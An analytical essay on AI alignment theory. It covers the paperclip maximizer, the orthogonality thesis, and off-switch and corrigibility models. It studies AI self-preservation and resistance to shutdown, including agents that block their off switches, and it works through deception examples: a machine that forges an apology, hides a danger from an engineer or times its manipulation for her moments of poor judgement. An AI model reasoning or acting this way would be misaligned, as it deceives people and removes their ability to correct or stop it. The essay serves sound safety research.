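# Whether understanding human decisions would make an AI wise enough to override a narrow goal

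## The claim and its premises

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it to illustrate how a machine might far exceed human ability and still have a completely arbitrary goal. In his version, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine then turns first the Earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal. It has no malice toward people, who matter to its goal only as obstacles or raw material.

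Many readers find the paperclip machine odd. People would try to stop it, so to get its way it would have to know who is likely to notice, who would try to switch it off and what would reassure them. These readers think a machine that perceptive would almost certainly see that a universe of paperclips is worth nothing to anybody. The forum user aidalahlou argues in *aidalahlou's quick takes* that a truly superior agent could question its goal, so a paperclip disaster would require a machine that understands other minds less well than current models do. Müller and Cannon (2021) report in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called this oddity the "singularity paradox". The paradox is that people fear machines that are superintelligent yet too dumb for common sense.

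Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom" and social skills. He also expects such a machine to think better than humans about ethics, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning. A wise paperclip maximizer is a contradiction in terms if wisdom includes having good ends, but not if wisdom means sound judgement about what will work and what people would prefer on reflection. In the second sense, a wise machine could give excellent moral advice without acting on any of it. Much of the dispute depends on what people mean by words like "wisdom" and "intelligence", so the definitions have to come first.

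### Goals and kinds of intelligence

A *final goal* is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues as a means to a final goal. For the paperclip maximizer, making paperclips is the final goal, while acquiring steel, electricity and money and staying in operation are instrumental goals. Even without a built-in fear of death, the machine has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it makes more paperclips running than switched off.

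A *narrow goal* is a final goal that gives weight to very little, such as the number of paperclips or games won. Such a goal doesn't limit what the agent has to think about to achieve it, so a paperclip maximizer may well need to master metallurgy, contract law and psychology.

The resistance to new goals has a similar explanation. An agent that wants X has no reason to start wanting Y instead if it expects the change to make X less likely. This tendency to avoid changes to a final goal is called *goal preservation*. Bostrom limits the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal, so the argument may not apply to them.

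*Instrumental intelligence* is skill at finding means to given goals. *General intelligence* is the full range of human cognitive abilities, including, on some accounts, *evaluative depth*, the capacity to weigh reasons for and against one's own ends and change them accordingly. A chess program finds better and better moves without ever considering whether to play. In an example from Müller and Cannon, however, an adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI switches between the two kinds of intelligence, but the mathematician Olle Häggström has disputed this.

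### The orthogonality thesis

People who think a paperclip maximizer is possible usually appeal to the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that a possible agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so that an agent could be brilliant or dim and still have "more or less any final goal". By intelligence Bostrom means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His examples include an agent that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates the decimals of pi forever.

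The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to store a complicated set of motives. To count as having a goal at all, an agent may need to connect the goal to how it makes decisions, which takes some processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, went further and called the thesis false if taken literally. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to prove a statement constructed to be unprovable by the smarter being the agent would become. He also excludes extremely complex goals, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more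 or less any final goal outside those two classes.

These filters don't help the critic of the paperclip story, because "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short and doesn't mention intelligence, so it passes all of them. Müller and Cannon, who criticize the standard argument, also read "more or less" as covering paradoxical goals and implying no ethical limits.

Armstrong's argument for the restricted thesis begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but suppose an ideal agent like it had some goal G and tried to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve G. If it succeeded, the result would be an intelligent real-world agent with goal G. Someone who denies the thesis for G therefore has to hold that the ideal designer would fail. They also have to hold that a highly motivated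 human society with a million years and huge resources would fail, and that no course of training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He is more cautious about what people could build, and thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely in that case but don't prove it.

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis holds that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. The strong form adds that their existence involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to reach the goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, asks us to imagine an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many. The example shows that thinking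 well about paperclips requires no defect of intellect. It is weaker evidence about an agent for whom paperclips are the final goal, since the humans in the story want the wealth for other things and would stop when the payments stopped. A critic can accept the example and still doubt that a mind of great insight would go on wanting paperclips for their own sake.

### Four premises

The critic's claim, that a machine clever enough to foresee being switched off would also be wise enough to give up its narrow goal, needs an argument to carry it from the first half to the second. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

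1. Foreseeing and forestalling a shutdown requires a good model of people's decisions.
2. A good model of people's decisions includes an understanding of what they value and why.
3. Whoever understands those values comes to hold them to some degree.
4. An agent that holds them will let them override its narrow goal.

Suppose the maximizer runs a factory, and the night engineer notices an order for forty times the usual amount of steel. To keep running, the machine has to predict whether she will ignore the order, call her manager or shut the machine down. *Modelling people* means predicting what they will think, want and do, by whatever method. Perhaps she will let the order pass if she thinks it is a clerical error, but act at once if she thinks somebody could get hurt. To predict this correctly, the machine must have worked out that she cares more about her colleagues' safety than about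 a quiet shift. It then *understands a value* of hers, meaning that it can say or predict what someone who holds that value would judge and do.

So far the machine has learned facts about the engineer, which are as useful for deceiving her as for helping her. To *hold a value* goes beyond knowing such facts, because it means giving the value weight in one's own choices. The third premise is that the machine begins to value the colleagues' safety in this way because it has understood how their safety matters to the engineer.

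Even a machine that values human life, by the definition above, may sacrifice people for paperclips. If it gives each paperclip a weight of 1 and each human life a weight of 1,000, it will sacrifice a life for 1,001 paperclips. For the values to override the goal, either their weight has to become very large or the agent has to examine its goal, judge it worthless and drop it. Critics who speak of wisdom mostly mean the second, which requires evaluative depth as well as concern for people.

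People who hold the opposing view usually grant that a machine able to outmanoeuvre its operators would need a good model of them, including their values. Bostrom relies on this when he proposes asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would have judged various outcomes after very long and careful deliberation, which only a machine with a fine understanding of human values could do. In the same paper, he insists that the superintelligence's designers must supply its motives.

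The opposing view denies that understanding a value leads to holding it. Bostrom draws support from David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who thought that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom does not want the orthogonality thesis to depend on Hume, so he adds that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to outweigh any motive its beliefs produce. This challenges the last premise, because a machine could come to care a little about the engineer and her colleagues but care so much more about paperclips that its conduct does not change.

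### Impossible, unlikely or avoidable

The claim has three versions. In the strongest, no system of any design could have both good understanding and a narrow goal. In a more cautious version, the combination is unlikely in systems built the way people actually build them. In the weakest, the combination may well arise, but careful designers can prevent it.

The impossibility version appears mostly in self-published essays. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, calls the paperclip maximizer "a logical contradiction". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* argues in reply that any system sophisticated enough to turn human bodies into paperclips must also be able to recognize that a quantity of paperclips is purposeless as an ultimate goal. Its companion, *The Superwisdom Thesis*,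 defines intelligence as including the ability to tell better from worse.

Recognizing that a goal is purposeless by human standards is a matter of understanding, and this case assumes that an AI with that understanding would abandon the goal, which is exactly what opponents deny. The appeal to definition does not resolve this dispute, because a machine that lacks evaluative depth can be dangerous whether or not it deserves the word "intelligent". The *Critique* accepts this when it locates the real danger in "artificial near-intelligence", systems powerful enough to do massive harm but not sophisticated enough to see that their goals are incoherent.

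*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems that optimize, calls the view that wisdom is merely what a sufficiently intelligent system already does the "intelligence-completeness thesis". The paper rejects this view because intelligence means optimizing within an accepted goal, while wisdom means questioning whether the goal merits optimizing. This distinction is useful, but the paper also argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. That argument won't persuade anyone who already doubts the orthogonality thesis.

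Other critics claim only that a superintelligence with a narrow goal is unlikely. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a forum essay, concedes that the orthogonality thesis "remains logically possible in the abstract" but disputes it as a prediction about superintelligent descendants of today's large language models, which it argues will carry the deep structure of human values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes paperclip-type scenarios as "highly unrealistic", since knowledge and values evolved together in living things. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that broad competence can be separated from human values and common sense. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, grants that a genius paperclip maximizer is possible but denies that realistic training, selection and competition would produce one.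 If there is a single outcome, the post expects it to be the pursuit of intelligence itself rather than human morality or paperclips.

An argument against the impossibility version, which says that no system can combine good understanding with a narrow goal, does not refute the claim that few systems will. One coherent example, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute the impossibility version. Refuting the claim about rarity requires knowing something about how often the combination occurs among the systems that people build, which a single case can't show. Bostrom and Armstrong both say something close to this about their own thesis. Bostrom notes that it concerns logical possibility and implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Armstrong considers it relevant to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good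 goals.

The same gap blocks the opposite inference, that a highly intelligent machine will almost certainly have goals foreign to ours. Readers may draw this inference if they take "orthogonal" to mean "statistically unrelated" and reason that our goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. It would follow only if something picked machines' goals at random, and developers do not pick them that way. Bostrom does make one claim about practice, that a machine that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one with human-like values. This is an empirical conjecture from 2012, before developers trained large language models on human writing, and it needs its own evidence.

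The cautious version also has a difficulty, because a conclusion that depends on four tendencies is less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise held in 80 per cent of the cases where the earlier ones held, all four would hold in about 41 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Granting the first two premises, as the opposing view usually does, raises the figure to 64 per cent. Even then, more than a third of the machines able to outwit their operators would not be led by their understanding of human decisions to give up the paperclips, though some might lose their narrow goal in another way.

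## What foreseeing a shutdown requires

The critic's first premise is that a machine needs a good model of people's decisions to foresee and prevent a shutdown. Whether this is true depends on how much the machine has to foresee. Some machines could foresee and avoid a shutdown while knowing nothing about people.

### Degrees of foresight

A chess engine represents the pieces on the board, the legal moves and a score for how promising each position is. Being switched off isn't a position on the board, so the engine can't take it into account. If someone reaches for the plug, the engine keeps searching for checkmate. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Getting better at chess wouldn't lead it to do that or to account for being unplugged, because a stronger engine only searches further ahead through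 chess moves.

Suppose a delivery robot plans with a model of its building, and the model contains an event called "off", after which the robot does nothing more and the coffee it is carrying doesn't arrive. In the robot's records, 30 of 100 trips through the east corridor ended in "off", but no trip through the slower west corridor did. If a delivered coffee is worth 10 points and the slower route subtracts 1, the east corridor is worth 7 points on average and the west corridor 9, so the robot goes west.

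To foresee and prevent a shutdown, the robot has to represent that it might be shut off, that no coffee arrives if it is, and how its route affects the probability of a shutdown. It doesn't have to represent the cause, so the calculation is the same whether the east corridor contains a faulty charging plate or a security guard with a remote control. The robot can do all this without any model of people, which makes the first premise false as a general claim.

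The robot's method stops working if the guard starts to walk around. The robot then has to predict when she will press the switch, which means representing what she can see and how she tends to react. Perhaps she presses it whenever the robot carries something hot past a group of visitors. The robot could learn this from a log of her behaviour without representing that she has reasons. This counts as modelling people, since the definition allows any method, but the model gives no guidance about situations unlike those in the log.

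Predicting what a person believes about the machine also requires a model of the world as she sees it, which may differ from the truth. The night engineer, for instance, will let the huge steel order pass if she thinks it is a clerical error. A machine that represents her belief can work out that a forged apology from the purchasing department would change what she thinks without changing the order. Deliberate deception requires this kind of model. It also requires some grasp of what she cares about, because a careless engineer and a conscientious one act differently on the same belief.

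The premise therefore holds for the machine critics usually have in mind, which outwits alert people for long enough to turn the Earth into paperclips. It doesn't hold for every machine that can foresee being switched off, so a machine could become hard to switch off long before it understood people.

### Why staying on serves most goals

The robot's errand comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who remarked that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses the remark against the view that an AI would have no reason to resist a shutdown unless someone programmed it to preserve itself. The coffee robot can't reach its goal once it is off, and neither can the paperclip maximizer or a robot that looks for a cure for malaria. Staying on is an example of what Bostrom calls a *convergent* instrumental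 goal, which helps with many final goals in many situations.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) examines how much this argument lets us predict. He considers an agent whose goals we know nothing about, and represents our ignorance by drawing the value of each outcome at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He measures the agent's power by the range of *lotteries* (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) it can bring about. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. With some idealization, a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options.

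Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of options. If survival widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses to survive and will accept at least a small loss or risk to do so.

Real choices are seldom that simple, because staying on usually means giving something up. A robot that barricades itself in a cupboard is safe from the guard but can't deliver coffee. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes three of the four outcomes prefers to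 rule out the fourth, because it is then certain to get one it likes, whereas the other situation gives it at most a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. We can't predict which situation an agent will choose without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes.

Tarsney concludes that the argument contains some truth but may predict little about real machines. It predicts most about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help it achieve almost any goal. It predicts less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful agents face rivals and seizing power is risky. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real machines will have random goals, and he allows that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself. The argument is enough for the paperclip machine, because we know its goal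 and can see that a shutdown would frustrate it. If we don't know a machine's goal, the argument still gives us a reason to expect resistance, but other considerations may outweigh that reason.

### Where people's values enter the calculation

The robot that compared two corridors was applying the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to maximize *expected utility*. The agent chooses the act *a* for which this sum is largest:

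Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), taken over all outcomes *s*

P(*s* | *a*) is the probability, based on the agent's beliefs about the world, that outcome *s* follows if the agent does *a*. U(*s*) is the utility of that outcome, a number that measures how well it serves the agent's final goal.

Suppose the order for steel will yield a million paperclips if it goes through and none if the engineer stops it. The machine predicts that she will stop an unexplained order with probability 0.5. It also predicts that a note about the safety of the new storage racks would lower this to 0.1, but the lost time would mean 10,000 fewer paperclips. Ordering without the note yields 500,000 paperclips on average, and ordering with it yields 900,000 minus 10,000, or 890,000, so the machine writes the note.

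To choose that note, the machine had to know that the engineer worries more about her colleagues' safety than about the company's budget. This knowledge affects the calculation only by changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.1. Understanding her better would make the machine's probabilities more accurate, but U would still depend only on the number of paperclips.

U can also refer directly to people's values. If an agent's goal is to bring about whatever the engineer wants, everything it learns about her helps it work out what it should achieve as well as predict what will happen. But its U referred to her wishes from the start, so the agent didn't acquire that goal by learning about her.

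Real minds may not divide neatly into P and U, and Armstrong accepts that many designs don't. He calls the orthogonality thesis trivially true for an agent whose programmers can swap one utility function for another, so he argues separately about neural networks, evolved programs and humans. Tarsney calls it a "substantive assumption" that an agent maximizes expected utility, and he is sceptical of arguments that strong optimization must produce such agents. The rule shows that good understanding and a narrow goal can go together without contradiction, but it doesn't show how often training will produce a mind that works this way.

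### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed a simple game to find out when an agent that maximizes expected utility would not disable its off switch. A robot considering some act can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or announce the act and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The person knows whether the act would be good for her, but she can't write her preferences down as a formula, so the robot isn't sure what they are.

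For example, suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot is off, she gets 0. She stops the act only when it is bad.

The first agent wants what the person wants. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to it, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets her decide, she allows the good act and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent therefore defers, and expects 4 more than it would from going ahead, because deferring avoids a 0.4 chance of losing 10.

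Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally. If the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the act could be either good or bad for her, because the agent learns which it is from her decision.

Another agent values completing the act at 10, regardless of what the act is worth to the person. She will let the agent proceed with probability 0.6, so deferring has an expected value of 6 for the agent. If blocking the switch loses the agent 1, blocking is worth 9. The agent would accept a loss of up to 4 to block it.

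An agent whose goal is to be off welcomes the switch. If it values being off at 10 and the person presses the switch with probability 0.4, deferring to the person is worth 4, while switching itself off is worth 10.

| What the agent wants | Going ahead without asking | Switching itself off | Letting the person decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person wants | 2 | 0 | **6** |
| The act completed | **9** | 0 | 6 |
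| To be off | 0 | **10** | 4 |

The 9 already includes the loss from blocking. Subtracting the same loss from the other two agents' figures for going ahead would lower them to 1 and −1, but wouldn't change either agent's choice.

All three agents correctly predict that the person will press the switch with probability 0.4, and that she will do so exactly when the act is bad for her. They differ only in their goals, which lead one to defer to her, one to disable the switch and one to press it.

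The game also partly supports the critic, because understanding people can make a well-meaning agent safer. Suppose lightning switches the robot off instead of a person, with the same probability of 0.4 but regardless of whether the act is good. Waiting is then worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the agent that wants what the person wants, so it does better to protect itself and go ahead, which is worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent which treats the human as a random event never has a positive reason to defer. The well-meaning agent leaves a person's switch alone because it understands that the person presses it for a reason. The agent that wants completion still gets 6 by waiting and 9 by blocking, whether a person or lightning switches the robot off.

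*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's formal results on why agents may resist shutdown, and adds the possibility of a human's spoken request to shut down. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences would probably care about evading such a request, while an agent that cares little for those preferences would care little about disobeying. The paper argues that showing shutdown to be catastrophically difficult requires defending assumptions like these about how much future agents will care.

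### Agents that want to be off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would be useless if it could reach its goal at once, so its designers would put obstacles in the way and remove them when it has done some work for people. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. The goal would then work as a tripwire for dangerous abilities, because an agent that secretly learned to hack would open the safe and turn itself off.

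These agents are an exception to the rule that staying on serves most goals, but they could still misuse a good model of people. In an earlier paper on the shutdown problem, Nate Soares and colleagues warned that a shutdown-seeking agent would manipulate people into pressing the switch. In the game above, it would gain by persuading the person that a good act was bad. Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers could make misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down. For example, designers could respond to misbehaviour by slowly reducing the agent's computing power until it is barely running and can do nothing to hasten its shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson accept that such an agent might resist attempts to remove its goal of being shut down.

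*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a higher standard. People must be able to turn the agent off safely, and the agent must neither block the shutdown mechanism nor force its activation. It must also pursue its objectives effectively until it is shut down. The agent that values completion fails this standard because it blocks the switch, as does the shutdown-seeker, which presses it. The agent that wants what the person wants does neither in this example, though it would stop deferring to her if she made mistakes often enough.

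### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person misjudges the act with probability *e*, so that she sometimes stops a good act and sometimes allows a bad one. For the agent that wants what she wants, deferring is now worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, or 6 − 10*e*. Going ahead is still worth 2, so the agent stops deferring when *e* is above 0.4.

The error rate an agent will tolerate depends on how sure it is that the act is good. This agent tolerates a rate of up to 0.4, which is close to tossing a coin. In general, an agent that gives the act a probability *p* (above one half) of being good defers only while *e* is below 1 − *p*, which means it defers to someone who is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. An agent that is 99 per cent sure would override a person who errs more than one time in a hundred.

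Sometimes this is what we would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also study a more realistic kind of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about the act's worth follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

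σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an act as its value to her rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the agent's best guess. Deferring benefits the agent when it is very unsure and the person's decisions track what is good for her, but the benefit shrinks as the agent grows more confident. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

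Some of these models describe people who behave strangely. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticizes an earlier treatment for representing a non-rational human as someone who minimizes her own utility. In the numerical example, she would have an error rate of 1, and deferring to her would be worth −4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with too much uncertainty becomes ineffective because it can't tell which acts are worth proposing, so designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. A better understanding of people may make even a benevolent agent less obedient, since it would know how often they make mistakes. The error rate doesn't change the choice of the agent that values completion, because deferring is worth 6 − 2*e* to it, which is always less than the 9 it gets by blocking.

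### When nothing is left to learn

A benevolent agent defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned that the act is worth +10 to her, going ahead is worth 10, while deferring is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the probability that she mistakenly stops the act. Deferring is therefore no better than going ahead if she never makes mistakes, and worse if she sometimes does.

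The agent may also stop deferring before it knows everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide. Suppose blocking the switch reduces the value of the outcome by 1, and the agent can then find out for certain, without any further loss, whether the act is good. It will act only if the act is good, which is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Once the person's error rate exceeds 0.1, this is better than deferring, whereas the earlier limit was 0.4.

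If the agent has learned the truth, the person loses control but still gets what she wants. The danger is that the agent has settled on something false. MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, people might hope it will let them switch it off, since they would fill the universe with things in colours they like. But it can do better by its own goal if it refuses, finds out that the colour is red and makes red paperclips. This AI has good reason to study human tastes carefully, but its goal is still almost as narrow as making paperclips of any colour.

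Russell replied that the example builds in the error from the start, because an AI that considers only paperclips in a few colours must have begun by assigning zero probability to every other human preference. If it began with a broader range of possible preferences, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He added that if the AI's goals ended up only 0.1 per cent away from ours, so that we got 99.9 per cent of what we could have had, we would probably still do far better than by our own efforts.

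Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. It can foresee this point and defend itself until then. He thinks any learning rule we know how to state would leave the AI's best estimate far from what people value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct.

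*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error could produce such an AI. In its example, a safe act is worth 1 to the human. A risky act is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ stands for her preferences and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the act brings her either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a sign error makes the agent calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky act at 2 or 54, both more than the safe act's 1, and takes it whatever she says. The error and the harmful value of θ occur together in 5 per cent of cases. Her average loss from these cases is 2.5, which is more than the 2 she can gain at best.

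An off switch that the agent is free to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to do better by carrying on. Better knowledge of the human doesn't help either, because the agent can know θ exactly and still feed it into the wrong formula. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the human can tell it to take the safe act and switch it off if it disobeys, which earns her 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent will go around the place where the switch works if it can, much as the delivery robot avoided the east corridor. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified component rather than on the correctness of everything the agent believes about human values.

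*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about overconfidence. A robot will disobey even its first order if its model contains no preferences that would make the order sensible. An agent might also accept shutdown without being unsure of its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences, which would be neutral between running for a shorter and a longer time.

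### A planner that could serve any goal

In the off-switch game, the same ability to predict a person serves three different goals. Armstrong argues that this isn't limited to toy agents, against those who think a mind able to predict people in all their variety would understand too much to serve a narrow goal. He imagines an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a given decision. Someone connects the Oracle to an AI of merely human ability that has some goal G. Before each decision, the lesser AI asks the Oracle where each option would lead, then chooses the one that best serves G. Together, the two form a superintelligent system with goal G.

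If G is to make paperclips, the lesser AI might ask which of five messages would persuade the night engineer to approve the steel. Answering correctly requires a detailed understanding of the engineer, but using the answer only requires comparing numbers of paperclips.

Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must hold that nobody can build an Oracle. He finds this hard to believe, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions to choose between them. Someone who denies the thesis would have to say that only agents with certain goals can have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed.

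The critic's best reply is probably that an Oracle with real insight into people would refuse to answer such a question. But to defend the claim that the combination is impossible, the critic would have to show that nobody could ever build an Oracle that predicts people accurately and answers whoever asks. The critic could also say that the combined system isn't a single mind, since its understanding of the engineer and its goal of making paperclips belong to separate parts. That may be a fair point about what counts as a mind, but the engineer would receive the same persuasive message either way.

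Armstrong also suggests a way to use an AI that does care about people. Its owners promise it something very good in return for a day's work toward G, switch it off in the evening before they have to deliver it, and start a fresh copy the next morning. He admits that this may seem weaker than the Oracle argument. It works only if the AI doesn't foresee the shutdown, and an AI that understood its owners well probably would.

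## Predicting what people value without sharing it

The critic's third premise is that whoever understands people's values comes to hold them to some degree. In the steel example, knowing what the engineer cared about changed only the machine's estimate of how likely she was to stop the order. To test the premise, we will look at how a value enters such a forecast, then consider three arguments that the forecast could never be good enough unless the forecaster shared the value.

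### A value as a number in a forecast

A standard model of human choice gives the probability that the engineer presses the off switch as

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔU))

ΔU is how much better she thinks it is to press the switch than to leave it alone, and β measures how consistently she acts on such differences. With β = 1 and ΔU = 2, the probability that she presses it is 0.88. If she thinks the two options are equally good, ΔU is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

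The formula comes from a more general rule that gives each option a weight of exp(βU) and a probability equal to its share of the total weight. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) derives the two-option version by dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the weight of the chosen option. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the model's choices go from completely random when β is zero to always optimal as β approaches infinity.

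Suppose the paperclip machine has a log of the engineer's past decisions. She stopped 12 per cent of the odd orders that looked like clerical errors and 88 per cent of those that looked likely to hurt somebody. If β is 1, ΔU is −2 for the clerical errors and +2 for the dangerous orders, so apparent danger to a colleague adds 4 to ΔU, which gives the machine a numerical measure of her concern for her colleagues.

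The machine can bring the probability of a shutdown back down to 0.12 by making the order safe or by hiding the danger from the engineer. Both remove the 4, so the machine picks whichever loses fewer paperclips. Anyone who shared the engineer's value would see a great difference between the two.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β when training AI models on people's choices, so that judgements distorted by bias count for less. A manipulative machine could use the same idea to choose when to act, waiting until a person's β is low. If the engineer's β falls to 0.25 at four in the morning, the probability that she stops a dangerous order falls from 0.88 to 0.62, although she cares about her colleagues as much as ever.

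Developers who train AI models on human choices turn estimates of what people value into a goal the system pursues. That is a further decision by the developers, who could have used the same estimates to write better advertisements.

The formula is too simple to count as a full understanding of anyone. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the person's values. An engineer with β = 2 and ΔU = 1 presses the switch as often as one with β = 1 and ΔU = 2, so we can't tell from the log whether an engineer cares a little and acts on it reliably or cares a lot and acts erratically.

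The formula also assumes that adding a new option never changes the relative odds of the old ones. Suppose the factory installs a telephone, and the engineer thinks calling her manager about a dangerous order is exactly as good as pressing the switch. The formula gives each of these a probability of 0.47 and lowers the probability of doing nothing from 0.12 to 0.06. It therefore predicts that the telephone will halve the number of dangerous orders she lets through. But if she lets them through because she hasn't noticed the danger, a telephone won't help her notice it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of their limited rationality.

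A richer model could still treat her values as facts to calculate with. The harder problem is estimating ΔU when the log contains nothing like the present case. The machine must then work out how the situation would seem to her, and some philosophers think it couldn't do so from the outside.

### Applying "cruel" to a new case

The philosopher John McDowell made an influential argument of this kind about *thick* evaluative concepts, such as "cruel" and "kind", which are more specific than "good" and "bad". Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

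1. People who share the concept of cruelty don't apply it on a whim, so something must unite the acts they call cruel.
2. No feature that we could describe without evaluating anything is common to all these acts and only these. Philosophers call such a concept *shapeless*.
3. A list of descriptive features therefore only summarizes the cases so far, and a new case may always defeat it.
4. To apply the concept correctly to new cases, one has to appreciate its evaluative point.

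Kirchin illustrates this with a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing her may be cruel, but it may be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to let her have it anyway. An anthropologist who recorded only facts like these would need to add a clause for each new complication. A machine that relied on such a list would eventually mispredict what the engineer finds cruel, and therefore when she will reach for the switch.

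Even if all four steps are right, the critic still has to show that appreciating the point of a concept means sharing it. But according to Kirchin, McDowell took it for granted that an anthropologist can understand a community's evaluative concepts without sincerely making its evaluations.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described an observer who imaginatively takes up a community's viewpoint and learns to anticipate how its members will use their concepts, without endorsing what they say. Kirchin tests this idea with an imaginary group whose concept resembles our "taboo", except that it applies only to the activities of physically disabled people, never applies after dark and carries the death penalty. An anthropologist could learn to apply this concept by imagining and pretending, though she would presumably be appalled by it throughout.

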